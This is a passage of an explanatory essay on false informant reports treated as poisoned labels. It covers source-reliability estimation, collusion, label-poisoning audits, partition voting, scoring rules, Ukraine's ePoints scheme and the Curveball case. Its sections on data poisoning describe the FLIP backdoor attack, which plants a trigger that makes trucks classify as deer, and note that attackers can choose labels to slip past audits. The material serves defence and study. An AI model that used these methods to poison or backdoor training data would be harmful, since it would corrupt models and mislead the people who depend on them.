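Samet saw some of these difficulties in 1975. He hoped computer models could use the single probability he proposed, but expected "formidable problems" in getting people to supply valid ones. For an officer's ratings to be valid, about 70 per cent of the reports rated at 70 per cent should turn out to be true. He suggested training officers with feedback on their results, and keeping separate reliability records for the different kinds of information a source provides. Separate records could help with interested informants if the agency kept one for each informant's accusations against people the informant had quarrelled with, though most informants would have made too few such accusations to measure their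 reliability.

An agency can also calculate the score with a range of plausible values and see whether the decision changes. In the town, the group's score stays below the threshold whether each driver's label is 0.03 or 0.23, so the police don't need to know exactly how dishonest the dealer is. If a person would be flagged only under the most generous assumption about the informant, an investigator should check the informant before anyone acts on the score.

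### The case for rough grades

A more modest defence of grading is that it records some doubt about a report with very little effort. An officer can assign a letter and a number without knowing any error rates. Readers disagree about what the grades mean in percentages, but the captains in Samet's study mostly agreed on which reports deserved more belief, which is enough to decide which ones to check first. British police staff are supposed to seek corroboration before acting on information from an untested or unreliable source.

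The captains thought the scales were a little better than "slightly adequate" at the start of the experiment and a little worse than that at the end. Most blamed any problems on the officers who used the scales, not on the scales. Samet disagreed, but he did not test what happens when officers have no grades.

Grades also give an engineer more options than yes-or-no labels. An engineer can convert a grade into a label or a weight, and change the conversion if it proves wrong, but cannot recover a grade from a label. Even a simple mark of quality, like the "confirmed" field in the Phoenix database, can mislead if someone treats blank entries as answers.

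The shopkeeper who accused the mechanic's son was a new source repeating what his cousin had told him. An officer might have graded his report F3, and the list would then have shown F3 beside the son's name, whereas the training data had only a 1. An analyst who saw the grade would know that the case against the son was weak, but still wouldn't know about the debt.

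## Finding false labels by statistical means

An analyst who doesn't know about the shopkeeper's debt can still look for signs in the data that a label is wrong. Other sources may disagree about the mechanic's son, or his record may look nothing like those of other suspects. Researchers have developed several methods that use such signs, mostly to correct mistakes by careless paid labellers or to stop attackers who tamper with image collections. They have tested these methods on photographs, film reviews, handwritten digits and networks of scientific papers. None of the studies discussed here used informants' reports, so their results are only a rough guide to how the methods would perform on such reports.

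### Judging sources by how often they agree

An agency can estimate how reliable its sources are even if it never learns the truth about the people they reported. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They designed it for medical records, where several doctors may record the same patient's history differently.

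Suppose several sources each say whether each man in a group is a militant. In the model, a source has a chance *h* of naming a man who is a militant and a chance *f* of naming a man who is not. The model assumes that *h* is the same for every militant, that *f* is the same for every non-militant, and that the sources make their mistakes independently.

If the agency knew who the militants were, it could count each source's mistakes. If it knew how often each source was wrong, it could work out who the militants probably were. It knows neither, so it starts from a guess, often the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

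1. Treat the current probabilities as correct, and use them to calculate *h* and *f* for each source and *p*, the overall share of militants.
2. Treat *h*, *f* and *p* as correct, and recalculate the probability that each man is a militant.

The second step is Bayes' rule with one likelihood ratio for each source:

*odds that a man is a militant = p / (1 − p) × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ …*

Here *r* is *h / f* for a source who named the man, and *(1 − h) / (1 − f)* for a source who cleared him. The agency repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing.

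A model that estimates each labeller's accuracy can overrule a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* gives an example in which two of three labellers choose one answer, but the other has a probability of 0.89 because it is much more common and the third labeller is more accurate. A labeller who ignores the truth has no effect on the result. If the model has identified a labeller who is always wrong, it can reverse his answers, which makes them as useful as those of a labeller who is always right.

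Sources who coordinate their lies break the assumption of independence. Suppose five sources judge the same 100 men. Two are honest and make no mistakes. The other three tell the truth about everyone except 20 innocent men from a rival clan, whom they have agreed to accuse.

| Men | Number | Three colluding sources | Two honest sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militants | 30 | Militant | Militant |
| Innocent members of the rival clan | 20 | Militant | Not a militant |
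| Other innocent men | 50 | Not a militant | Not a militant |

The majority vote labels 50 of the men as militants. Judged against that result, the colluders have perfect records, while the honest sources seem to have missed 20 of the 50 militants, or 40 per cent. The second step therefore gives the colluders far more weight. A perfect record would make the odds infinite, so engineers usually allow for a little error. With an allowance of 1 per cent, the calculated odds that a member of the rival clan is a militant are more than 150,000 to 1. Further rounds change almost nothing.

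The agency would reach the correct answer if it happened to start from an honest source's judgements instead of the majority vote. But even then, the correct answer would fit the model less well than the false one, because it requires three supposedly independent sources to have made the same 20 mistakes, while the false answer requires only two sources to have done so.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) presents a method to look for colluders. It measures how often each pair of labellers agrees and uses the pattern to sort the labellers into two groups. The pattern cannot show which group is honest, so the agency must either know one labeller it can trust or assume that most are honest. With one trusted labeller, the method did better than competing methods in most of the paper's simulations, even when colluders were in the majority.

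An informant could still evade this method. For a yes-or-no question, it requires more than four honest sources, and the example has two. It also failed to detect colluders who imitated honest labellers and lied about only a small share of the items, as an informant with a single enemy would. The colluders in these tests were simulated, and Passonneau and Carpenter found no sign of deliberate lying in the data they collected themselves.

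Simple majority voting is sometimes safer than Dawid and Skene's method. According to *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013), the method can find the right answers even when most labellers are spammers, but it is more sensitive than voting to failures of its assumptions. It might protect an agency better than voting does against careless sources, but less well against coordinated ones.

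Many agencies could not use either method, because informants seldom report on the same people and rarely list the people they consider innocent. If only the shopkeeper has mentioned the mechanic's son, there is no agreement between informants to measure.

### Looking for labels that do not fit

Other methods need only one label per person. An engineer can compare each person with the people whose records are most similar and flag the person's label if most of them do not share it, or train a model on everyone else and flag the label if it differs from the model's prediction.

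*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) tested such audits on 50,000 small training photographs. An attack called FLIP had changed 1,500 of the labels, or 3 per cent, without altering the photographs. A model trained on these labels behaved almost normally on unaltered pictures, but it classified 99.7 per cent of trucks as deer when a faint pattern was added to the pictures. Another version of the attack made the model classify dogs as cats.

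To compare photographs, an audit must describe each one by a set of features. Many existing defences take these features from a model trained on the suspect labels. Dey and Islam found that this makes the comparison almost useless, because training has already made the mislabelled pictures look similar to others with the same label. They measured the chance that a check would rate a randomly chosen false label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. For dogs labelled as cats, a check against similar pictures scored 0.546 with features learned from the suspect labels, barely better than guessing. The same check scored 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model that was not trained on these labels.

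They then deleted the suspicious pictures and retrained the model. SPECTRE, the older defence in this comparison, takes its features from the model trained on the false labels:

| Defence | Pictures deleted | Attack success, trucks as deer | Pictures deleted | Attack success, dogs as cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.7% | 0 | 94.7% |
| SPECTRE | 10,000 | 1.0% | 10,000 | 51.3% |
| Audit with DINOv2 features | 2,981 | 0.2% | 2,728 | 24.3% |

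The two attacks differ in how easily a false label can pass as a true one. Dey and Islam counted the pictures that an attacker could relabel without most of their neighbours contradicting the new label. They found 265 dogs that could pass as cats, but no trucks that could pass as deer. The audit eliminated only the truck attack, and trucks and deer were the only pair they tested with a count of zero.

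An audit that is better at finding false labels does not always produce a safer model. When dogs were labelled as cats, Confident Learning, a widely used method, scored slightly higher than the best audit at telling false labels from true ones. But when both deleted the same number of pictures, the attack succeeded 67 per cent of the time after Confident Learning and 26 per cent after the audit. The score depends mostly on the easy cases, while only the most suspicious pictures are deleted. The best audit was also the easiest to evade. When the attacker chose false labels to get past it, it found 1.4 per cent of them, while a cruder check found 58.5 per cent of the same labels.

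An informant may evade an audit without knowing that it exists. The fish dealer's twelve drivers had the same recorded habits as 40 other labelled people, ten of them smugglers. His accusations bring the number labelled "member" to 22, and each of the 22 has 51 neighbours in the data, 30 of them labelled "not a member". The drivers' false labels therefore look no more suspicious than the smugglers' true ones. A rule that deleted every label contradicted by most neighbours would delete all 22, and the group's risk score would fall to zero.

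The army's list has a similar problem because nearly everyone on it belongs to a group made up mostly of unlisted people. For a listed man in the clan that the informant accused, 96 per cent of the other members are unlisted. For a listed man who phoned the safe house, 97 per cent of the other callers are unlisted, so the correct labels would look slightly more suspicious than the false ones.

An agency may also struggle to find features that the false reports have not influenced. A record of calls to watchlisted numbers, for example, depends on who put those numbers on the watchlist. DINOv2 also had the advantage of having learned from web images much like the test photographs, and Dey and Islam warn that it might do worse on medical scans or satellite images. Unlike a photograph of a truck, a man's phone records may not show whether his label is correct.

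### Training a model to tolerate false labels

Engineers can also leave suspicious labels in the data and try to make the model less sensitive to them. Some methods for doing this assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong.

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, avoid that assumption by training the model against a simulated attacker. Their method, FLORAL, uses a support vector machine, a model that draws a boundary between two classes. The model gives each training example a weight, and the examples with the largest weights determine where the boundary lies. Training then repeats three steps:

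1. The simulated attacker finds the examples with the most weight.
2. It reverses the labels of a random selection of them.
3. The model adjusts its weights slightly to fit the altered labels.

Over many rounds, the boundary comes to depend less on any single label. On a simple artificial dataset with 20 per cent of the labels poisoned, FLORAL finished training with 86.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.1 per cent for an ordinary support vector machine.

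The advantage was much smaller on real text. When Bal and colleagues poisoned 40 per cent of the labels in a set of film reviews, FLORAL scored 86.4 per cent and the language model RoBERTa scored 77.2. An ordinary support vector machine using RoBERTa's features scored 85.8, so most of FLORAL's improvement over RoBERTa did not come from the simulated attacker. With 10 per cent of the labels poisoned, all three scored between 90.3 and 90.4 per cent.

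Bal and colleagues report that FLORAL also neutralised only 25 to 35 per cent of the false labels already in the training data. They judge it mainly by overall accuracy, which is a poor measure of how well it resists attacks on small groups.

The informant's 20 accusations against the clan would be a hard test for these methods. They all support the same pattern, so a model that relied less on any one of them could still learn it from the other 19. If engineers made the model ignore small clusters of labels, it would also miss a small armed group that an honest source had correctly identified.

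### Splitting the sources and taking a vote

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines their predictions by vote. A false example can affect only the model trained on the part that contains it, so an attacker needs many false examples to change the result unless the vote is close.

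An agency could adapt this method by assigning whole sources to parts, so that everything one informant has reported goes to the same model. Suppose it divides its sources among 50 parts, and 38 of the resulting models clear a man while 12 flag him. If 12 corrupt sources each changed one model's vote, he would still be cleared by 26 to 24. A thirteenth could produce a tie. If ties go against the winner, the number of corrupt sources that the result can withstand is

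*(winning votes − losing votes − 1) / 2, rounded down.*

A vote of 38 to 12 is guaranteed to stand against up to 12 lying sources, however many lies each one tells and however well he chooses them. The method would work well against the man who accused 20 members of the clan, because all his accusations would go to only one of the 50 models.

The drawback is that each model has less training data. The army's list has 200 names, so with 50 parts each model would train on four names on average. With five parts, each would train on about 40, but even a unanimous vote would withstand only two corrupt sources. If one allied unit had supplied half the names, its model would train on 100 and the rest would be divided among the other models.

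Levine and Feizi reduce this loss of accuracy by training every model on all the data without labels, along with the labels in its own part. This would suit an army that has phone records for a whole population. On handwritten digits, the answers for at least half of the test images were guaranteed not to change even if more than 600 labels, or 1 per cent of the total, were false. The voting models were over 93 per cent accurate, whereas ordinary models for this task exceed 99 per cent. On the harder task of recognising objects in photographs, the guarantee for at least half of the test images held against more than 300 false labels. When the attacker could also add or remove pictures, it held against only nine changes. Informants may also add to the data, by accusing a person the agency had no record of.

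This drawback may be partly unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is correct, split-and-vote methods come within a constant factor of that limit, provided their models need as little data as possible to learn.

An informant can get around the guarantee by persuading his cousins to repeat the story under their own names, because the agency may then assign their reports to different parts. He can also corrupt an input that all the models share. When the fish dealer gets his competitor's phone number onto the watchlist, the false feature reaches all 50 models, so a unanimous vote offers no protection.

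The agency must also know which reports came from the same person. The Phoenix database did not identify individual informers, so nobody could divide it in this way. The guarantee also covers only whether corrupt sources changed the result, so the vote can still be wrong if the honest sources are mistaken.

### Calculating the worst case exactly

A vote can be safer than the formula implies, because the formula assumes that one false label is always enough to change a model's answer. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) instead calculates whether any set of false labels, up to a given size, could change a prediction. A very wide neural network behaves like a support vector machine, so optimisation software can answer this question exactly.

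They applied this to networks of linked items, such as scientific papers that cite each other. Risk models may use similar networks of people who phone each other. In one test, the model learned from only 20 labels to sort papers into two subjects. They first considered an attacker who wanted to damage as many predictions as possible with a single set of false labels. On average, 86 per cent of a standard model's predictions were certain to stay the same with one false label, 56 per cent with two and 47 per cent with three.

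An attacker who cares about only one paper can falsify the labels that most affect the prediction for it. With four false labels out of 20, no prediction was safe from such an attacker. An informant who wants one rival arrested also has a single target, though he is unlikely to know which false labels would work best.

The calculation becomes impractical beyond a few hundred labels, which rules out most image collections, but a list of 200 suspects may be short enough. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster version that works under certain conditions and combines it with voting. In one test on photographs, dividing the data into ten large parts protected the median correctly classified picture against 219 false labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 small parts. Using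 fewer parts would help an agency with a short list. But the result counts false labels rather than corrupt sources, and an informant who supplies dozens of names may be able to change even a robust model's vote by himself.

### What signatures and tamper-proof logs prove

Some proposed defences protect the record from tampering. Dahme suggests giving each training example a digital fingerprint calculated from its data and label. Software combines these fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint represents the whole dataset. The agency signs that fingerprint and publishes it in a log that nobody can rewrite. If someone later changes even one label, the dataset's fingerprint no longer matches the published one, and the training program stops.

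This is a strong defence against a clerk or hacker who alters the files, but not against an accusation that was false when the agency recorded it. If the fish dealer signed his statement about the twelve drivers, the signature could prove that he made it and that nobody had changed it, even though the drivers were innocent.

Signed records of who supplied each label can still help the other defences, because an agency needs them to assign sources to parts and to find everything an informant reported once he is caught lying. The agency could store a code instead of the informant's name, as long as someone it trusted could identify him.

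### Investigating a random sample again

The most direct way to find false reports is to choose some at random and investigate them afresh. Suppose 10 per cent of a source's reports are false. The chance that a randomly chosen report is true is 0.9, so the chance that all of *n* such reports are true is about 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times. After 29 reports this is 4.7 per cent. Investigators who check 29 cases therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false report, if they recognise it when they see it. The number rises quickly as lies become rarer:

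| Share of the source's reports that are false | Cases to check for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These figures assume that the source has made many reports. If he has made only 40 and four are false, 21 checks are enough, but that is more than half of his reports. If investigators recognise only 60 per cent of the false reports they examine, the number of checks needed when 10 per cent of reports are false rises from 29 to 49.

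A single false report may be an honest mistake. Suppose 2 per cent of an honest source's reports are wrong, and 10 per cent of another source's are. Investigators could check 100 reports from each and suspect any source with at least five false ones. They would catch the worse source about 98 per cent of the time and wrongly suspect the honest one about 5 per cent of the time. They would still have to find out why a source was wrong more often.

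The new findings, like the labels used to test a model, must not depend on the original source or on records based on what he said. Checking the paperwork, as California's auditor did with CalGang, cannot establish whether someone belonged to a gang. Investigators may also be unable to establish the truth about someone who has died or fled, and counting every unresolved report as true would hide some of the lies.

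Re-investigation can expose collusion that agreement between sources would hide. The three colluders in the earlier example named 50 men, 20 of them innocent. If investigators checked 29 of those 50 at random, they could expect to find about 12 innocent men. The results would also give the agency a better starting point than a majority vote for estimating its sources' error rates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human-labelled examples as such a starting point when combining the judgements of two language models.

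The main obstacle is the cost of the investigations. An agency with 500 informants would need 14,500 investigations to check 29 reports from each. It could instead investigate one random sample of all its reports to estimate how common false reports are, but it would learn little about most individual informants.

A random sample is also likely to miss an informant who lies only about one enemy. If he has made 100 reports and one is false, investigators who check 29 at random have only a 29 per cent chance of examining the false one. They would do better to check every report about someone the informant is known to be in dispute with, and to sample the rest at random.

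## Rewards, penalties and checks that make lying unprofitable

An agency that can't investigate every report can try to make false ones less profitable. It can lower the reward for lying by paying only for claims it has verified, or by paying for accuracy. It can also punish liars and turn away accusers who won't give their names. Each of these measures also burdens honest informants, some of whom will stop reporting.

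### Paying Ukrainian units for filmed strikes

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme, also called ePoints, rewards military units for what they hit. A unit films its strikes and receives points for those that officials verify. It spends the points on drones and other equipment in an online marketplace run by Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency. The programme began as a pilot in August 2024, according to *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports in *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment* (2026) that nearly 95 per cent of units that operate drones have joined. These units report their own results, as did the Colombian soldiers who passed off murdered civilians as guerrillas.

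The point values are officially secret (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Ukraine turns war into a video game*), but officials have disclosed many of them. Brave1's director gave several to Petrov in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement*, and the trade site DroneXL relayed others in late 2025. In the newest change, on 4 December 2026, the government raised the reward for shooting down jet-powered drones (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*).

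| Result | Latest disclosed points |
|---|---|
| Russian soldier killed or wounded | 12 |
| Drone operator killed | Twice an infantryman |
| Tank immobilised | 20 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 |
| Soldier captured with the help of a drone | 120 |
| Jet-powered attack drone shot down | Five times a propeller-driven one |

Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) valued the National Guard's 1.7 million points at $195 million, or about $115 a point. At that rate, killing or wounding one soldier earns a unit roughly $1,400 worth of equipment. Nobody is supposed to profit personally, but a unit short of drones has a strong reason to want the equipment.

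Crews upload their footage to DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield software, and analysts in Kyiv check it. Pilots told Shevko they need footage from the attacking drone as it closes in and a zoomed view of the result from a second drone. In the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, analysts said they classify each target as hit or destroyed and award points accordingly.

This is a much stricter test than the Colombian army set, because people outside the unit examine evidence that the unit would struggle to fake. Those people are less independent of the government than of the unit. *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) identifies the checking body as a fund under the digital ministry. Mykhailo Fedorov headed that ministry when he introduced the scheme, and he now heads the defence ministry, which publicises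 the verified totals. *Ukraine's drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) put the number of Russians killed or wounded by drones between January and 25 October at 302,000.

The analysts are also very busy. Ukraine recorded 257,264 drone hits in October, according to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026). That is an average of about one every ten seconds, so unless there are a great many analysts, they can't spend long on each.

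A widely shared video alleged that soldiers were uploading old or AI-generated clips to earn points. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation alleging “corruption”* traced the story to a Telegram channel impersonating a Ukrainian brigade and found no evidence for the allegation. As Ukraine's national news agency, Ukrinform has an interest in defending the scheme, but the video's makers offered nothing that anyone could check. The number of false claims that get past the analysts is unknown.

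### Real strikes without points

Strict verification also rejects true claims. One pilot told Shevko that crews often lack one of the two recordings. The attacking drone's camera may fail just before impact, or the second drone may be busy directing artillery. Another soldier said that missions 10 or 15 kilometres behind Russian lines didn't count because nobody could film the result. In *Ukraine’s drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago* (Mukhina, 2026), the commander of Ukraine's drone forces says the real toll is higher than the official totals because his pilots count only losses verified in DELTA.

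Units that can't spare a second drone to film lose the most, because they earn fewer points and so get fewer drones, which widens the gap between them and established units. An agency that paid civilian informants only for documented accusations would similarly favour people with cameras and free time over a frightened neighbour who saw something once.

When several units fire at the same target, they have to settle who gets the credit. A soldier complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and said that some deliberately attacked vehicles that were already disabled. These repeat attacks are harder to catch than faked footage, because the film shows a real drone hitting a real vehicle. An analyst would have to recognise the vehicle from an earlier clip.

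The points also affect whether units share intelligence. Shevko found that some withheld it from neighbouring units. However, a colonel he interviewed blamed a selfish minority of commanders, and described two units that each insisted the other take the credit for a disputed vehicle. According to DroneXL, the government now gives reconnaissance teams points for marking targets that another unit strikes, so they have less reason to withhold intelligence.

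### What a video can't show

According to Averre, engineers train target-recognition systems on an archive of about five million annotated battlefield images, most of them from DELTA. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* that DELTA already uses networks trained on such images to identify ground and air targets. The ministry also links the ePoints data to AI training, but it has not explained whether an analyst's decision to award points becomes a label or whether other people annotate the images afresh.

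If the clips do enter the training data, the rules for awarding points will probably influence which targets the data shows most. Targets that are easy to film and well rewarded will appear often, and those deep behind the lines will appear less, even if every label is correct.

A video can confirm a hit because it shows the explosion and its effects, which a second camera can record from another angle. A man's membership in an armed group depends on his past and his dealings with other people, which the camera didn't film. In one night clip that Fedorov showed a journalist, the target "resembled a white blob more than a human being", according to an article excerpted by Magzter.

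In Ukraine, an analyst can infer much of what a film doesn't show from where it was shot. Almost anyone in a Russian trench is a Russian soldier, so the base rate is close to 100 per cent even without the film. In a town where one adult in 100 belongs to an armed group, an equally clear film of a man dying in his doorway would provide almost no evidence of whether he was a member. Film of a rifle beside him would help only if nobody could have planted it.

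Even at the front, some rewards depend on who the target was. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators* reported that a unit earns twice as many points for eliminating a drone operator as for an ordinary infantryman. This gives the unit a reason to report someone it can't clearly identify as an operator. A controller or an antenna in the picture might show whether the person was one, but often neither will be visible.

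Police could also withhold payment until they have verified the informant's report. If the Dallas police had paid their informant only after a laboratory test confirmed the drugs were real, he would have earned nothing from bags of gypsum. But an informant who planted real cocaine would still have been paid, because the test identifies the powder and not the person who put it there.

### Paying for accurate probabilities

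Paying a fixed sum for each correct accusation encourages an informant to name anyone who might be guilty. Under a scoring rule, his payment depends on the probability of guilt he states and whether the accused turns out to be guilty. The rule is proper if he maximises his expected payment by stating the probability he believes. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known proper rule in 1950 for judging weather forecasts.

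Suppose the police ask an informant how likely it is that a certain man is a smuggler. He answers *r*, a number between 0 and 1, and once investigators know the truth, the police pay him

*$100 × (1 − (x − r)²),*

where *x* is 1 if the man is a smuggler and 0 if he isn't. If the informant really believes the chance is 0.3 and says so, he expects $79. If he says 0.9 to sound impressive, he expects only $43. In general, stating *r* when he believes *p* costs him $100 × (*r* − *p*)² on average, so the honest answer is always the best one.

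The rule needs an adjustment before anyone could use it, because in a town where 1 per cent of adults are smugglers, an informant who knows nothing can answer 0.01 about everybody and collect about $99 each time. The police can subtract what that answer would have earned. The honest answer of 0.3 is then worth $8.41 on average, but the informant receives $49 if the man is guilty and owes $9 if he isn't. Many people who honestly think a neighbour is probably innocent but worth checking would keep quiet, because they would lose money seven times out of ten. If the police covered their losses with a fixed fee, people who knew nothing would come forward just to collect it.

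The police must also find out the truth about men the informant rates as unlikely smugglers. If they investigate only the men he rates highly, he can avoid being scored on a man by giving him a low rating. They could investigate a random one in 20 of the low-rated men and multiply the payments for those men by 20, but they would then have to search houses where they don't expect to find anything.

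An informant's stake in the outcome can easily outweigh the payment. Suppose the police arrest anyone he rates at 0.8 or above, and a business rival's arrest is worth $20,000 to him, even if a court later clears the rival. If he believes the chance is 0.3, exaggerating to 0.8 costs him $25 on average, and the police would have to replace the $100 in the formula with more than $80,000 to deter him. If he believes the chance is 0.75, exaggerating costs him only 25 cents on average, and they would have to replace the $100 with more than $8 million.

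### Paying informants who agree

Often nobody learns whether an accusation was true. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced a method for such cases called peer prediction, which pays a person according to how well his report predicts someone else's report on the same thing. If both have seen some of the truth, an honest report predicts better than a made-up one. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is honest.

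Paying informants whenever they agree would not work, because two informants could get paid every time by calling everybody a smuggler. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) solves this by subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway. In a simple version, the police ask two informants about a list of men, half of whom are smugglers. They pay each informant $100 if both give the same answer about the same man, and take back $100 if one informant's answer about one man matches the other's answer about a different man.

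If each informant is right 80 per cent of the time and they make their mistakes independently, their answers match 68 per cent of the time when they are about the same man and 50 per cent of the time when they are about different men. Each informant therefore earns $18 per question on average. If both call everyone a smuggler, their answers always match in both cases and they earn nothing. They also earn nothing on average if one of them guesses at random.

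The informants can earn more by colluding. Suppose half the men on the list come from one clan, and the informants agree to accuse exactly those men. Their answers about the same man now always match, while their answers about different men match only half the time, so each informant earns $50 per question, nearly three times what the truth would pay. The payment formula rewards them for agreeing on any trait that varies from man to man, whether that is guilt or clan membership.

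An informant with a grudge can profit from lying even without an accomplice. If he thinks his rival is innocent but calls him a smuggler, the chance that the other informant agrees falls from 68 to 32 per cent, which lowers his expected payment by $36. That loss would not stop him if the arrest were worth $20,000 to him. To deter him, the police would have to offer more than $55,000 for each agreement.

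The method also penalizes an honest person who knows something that others don't. If a wife is the only person in the village who knows that her husband is a spy, and everyone else thinks he is harmless, she loses money by telling the truth.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) analyses how a company can pay a bonus to AI data labellers who do well on questions with known answers. These questions have to look like ordinary ones, or the labellers will make an effort only on them. A handler could test an informant in the same way by asking about men whose status he already knows. This would expose an informant who invents everything, but a patient liar would answer those questions correctly and lie about his rival.

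*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a single annotator who misreports to influence the trained model can pull the results of existing training methods arbitrarily far from what would be best for everyone. It also proves that, in the worst case, any method that removes all incentive for *k* annotators to lie performs *k* times worse than the best possible model. The paper's own method, which takes a median across annotators, comes close to removing the incentive when there are many annotators and plenty of data. A median limits the influence of one extreme opinion only when there are others to compare it with, so it can't help when only one person has reported on a man.

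### Punishing lies and ending anonymity

Penalties can influence informants who don't want the agency's money. In Texas, anyone who knowingly makes a false report of child abuse with intent to deceive commits a felony and owes the state a civil penalty of $1,000. New York treats a knowingly false report to its child-abuse register as a misdemeanour. Both states protect people who report in good faith.

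It is difficult to prove that someone knew a report was false. A father who accuses his former wife of neglect can say that he was worried, and usually nobody can show otherwise. The chance of punishment is therefore small, so raising the maximum sentence does little to deter informants who don't expect to be punished, and may do more to frighten honest people. A neighbour who hears a child screaming can't be sure what is happening, and may doubt that the authorities would believe she acted in good faith if she was wrong.

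False reports are easier to trace when informants give their names. Texas stopped accepting anonymous reports at its child-abuse hotline in September 2023. If a caller won't give a name, staff must explain that the state keeps callers' identities confidential and that the caller can go to the police instead. New York's legislature voted in 2025 to replace anonymous reports with confidential ones, in which the agency knows who called but does not ordinarily tell the family.

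Taking a caller's name in confidence lets an investigator call back with questions and lets the agency notice when one person has made five reports about the same family. In the Canadian survey of child-protection investigations, caseworkers judged anonymous informants to be among the most likely to lie, which gives some reason to expect a benefit. But confidentiality only helps an honest caller who trusts the agency. A woman living with a violent man may fear that he will guess who called, and an immigrant without papers may not want any official to have her name. Sending such callers to the police is unlikely to reassure them.

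Report counts from before and after such a law would be hard to interpret. Suppose a state receives 1,000 anonymous calls a year, of which 80 describe real abuse, 120 are deliberate lies and 800 are honest mistakes. Once the state requires names, three-quarters of the liars and a quarter of the other callers stop calling. Ninety families avoid an investigation prompted by a lie and 200 avoid one prompted by a mistake, but the state no longer hears about 20 cases of real abuse unless someone else reports them.

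If investigators recognised every true report, the share of these reports they confirm would rise only from 8 to 8.7 per cent. The state would also record 20 fewer abused children, which officials might mistake for a fall in abuse. To detect the loss, researchers would have to look outside the hotline's records, for example at whether hospitals were treating more injured children whom nobody had reported.

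### Reaching revenge and fear

Payment after verification works best against people who lie for money, because the agency controls the money. The same approach can work for prisoners if a prosecutor reduces a sentence only after independent evidence confirms the prisoner's story. A prisoner who knows nothing then has little to gain by inventing a name, but one who knows something that nobody can confirm also gets no reduction.

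Someone who wants revenge, like the villager who probably denounced the Greek mayor, gets his reward when the agency acts. To reduce that reward, the agency has to verify the accusation before it acts, not just before it pays. But verification takes time, and a child in danger may not be able to wait. In a custody dispute, the informant may want the investigator's visit itself, whatever the investigator finds.

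Penalties can deter a vengeful informant who has something to lose and believes he might be caught. They work less well on an ally the agency depends on, as the Americans depended on Puntland's forces in Somalia.

Rewards, penalties and checks work least well against lies told out of fear. If the army threatens to punish false reports, a villager who accuses others to clear himself may name someone who has fled or died and can't contradict him. The army would discourage such lies more if it stopped treating a villager's silence as evidence against him.

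## Withdrawing the reports of a discredited source

Even careful checks miss some false reports, and an agency may discover only years later that a source it believed had lied. It then has to find every report he made, every summary and list that used those reports, every model trained on them and every person flagged as a result. American intelligence agencies struggled with the first two tasks before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, even though they had no risk models to trace.

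### Curveball and an ignored notice

The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) examined why U.S. intelligence agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The agencies' claim that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile factories came mainly from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed his claims to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's human intelligence agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The CIA later suspected that he had made up his story to gain permanent asylum. By December 2002, one of its officers had noticed that he became less cooperative once he no longer needed help resettling.

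There were other warnings about Curveball. The foreign service would not let the Americans question him themselves. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it was inclined to believe much of what he said. Satellite images showed a wall across the route his mobile factories supposedly took, and analysts speculated that the Iraqis had built it to deceive them. Defense HUMINT thought its job was only to pass on his reports, and it never tried to vet him.

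The doubts weakened as they moved up the CIA. At a heated meeting in December 2002, the officer who had noticed the change in Curveball argued against relying on him, but the memo summarising the meeting played down her objections. The commission found no evidence that CIA leaders passed the doubts on to Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who used Curveball's claims in a speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The officials involved have different memories of who warned whom.

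By the end of October 2003, CIA analysts working in Iraq had concluded that Curveball's reporting was "all false". The CIA did not formally withdraw it until May 2004. Managers wanted to wait until investigators in Iraq had finished and the CIA had questioned Curveball in person. According to some analysts, managers also worried about how withdrawing the reporting would look.

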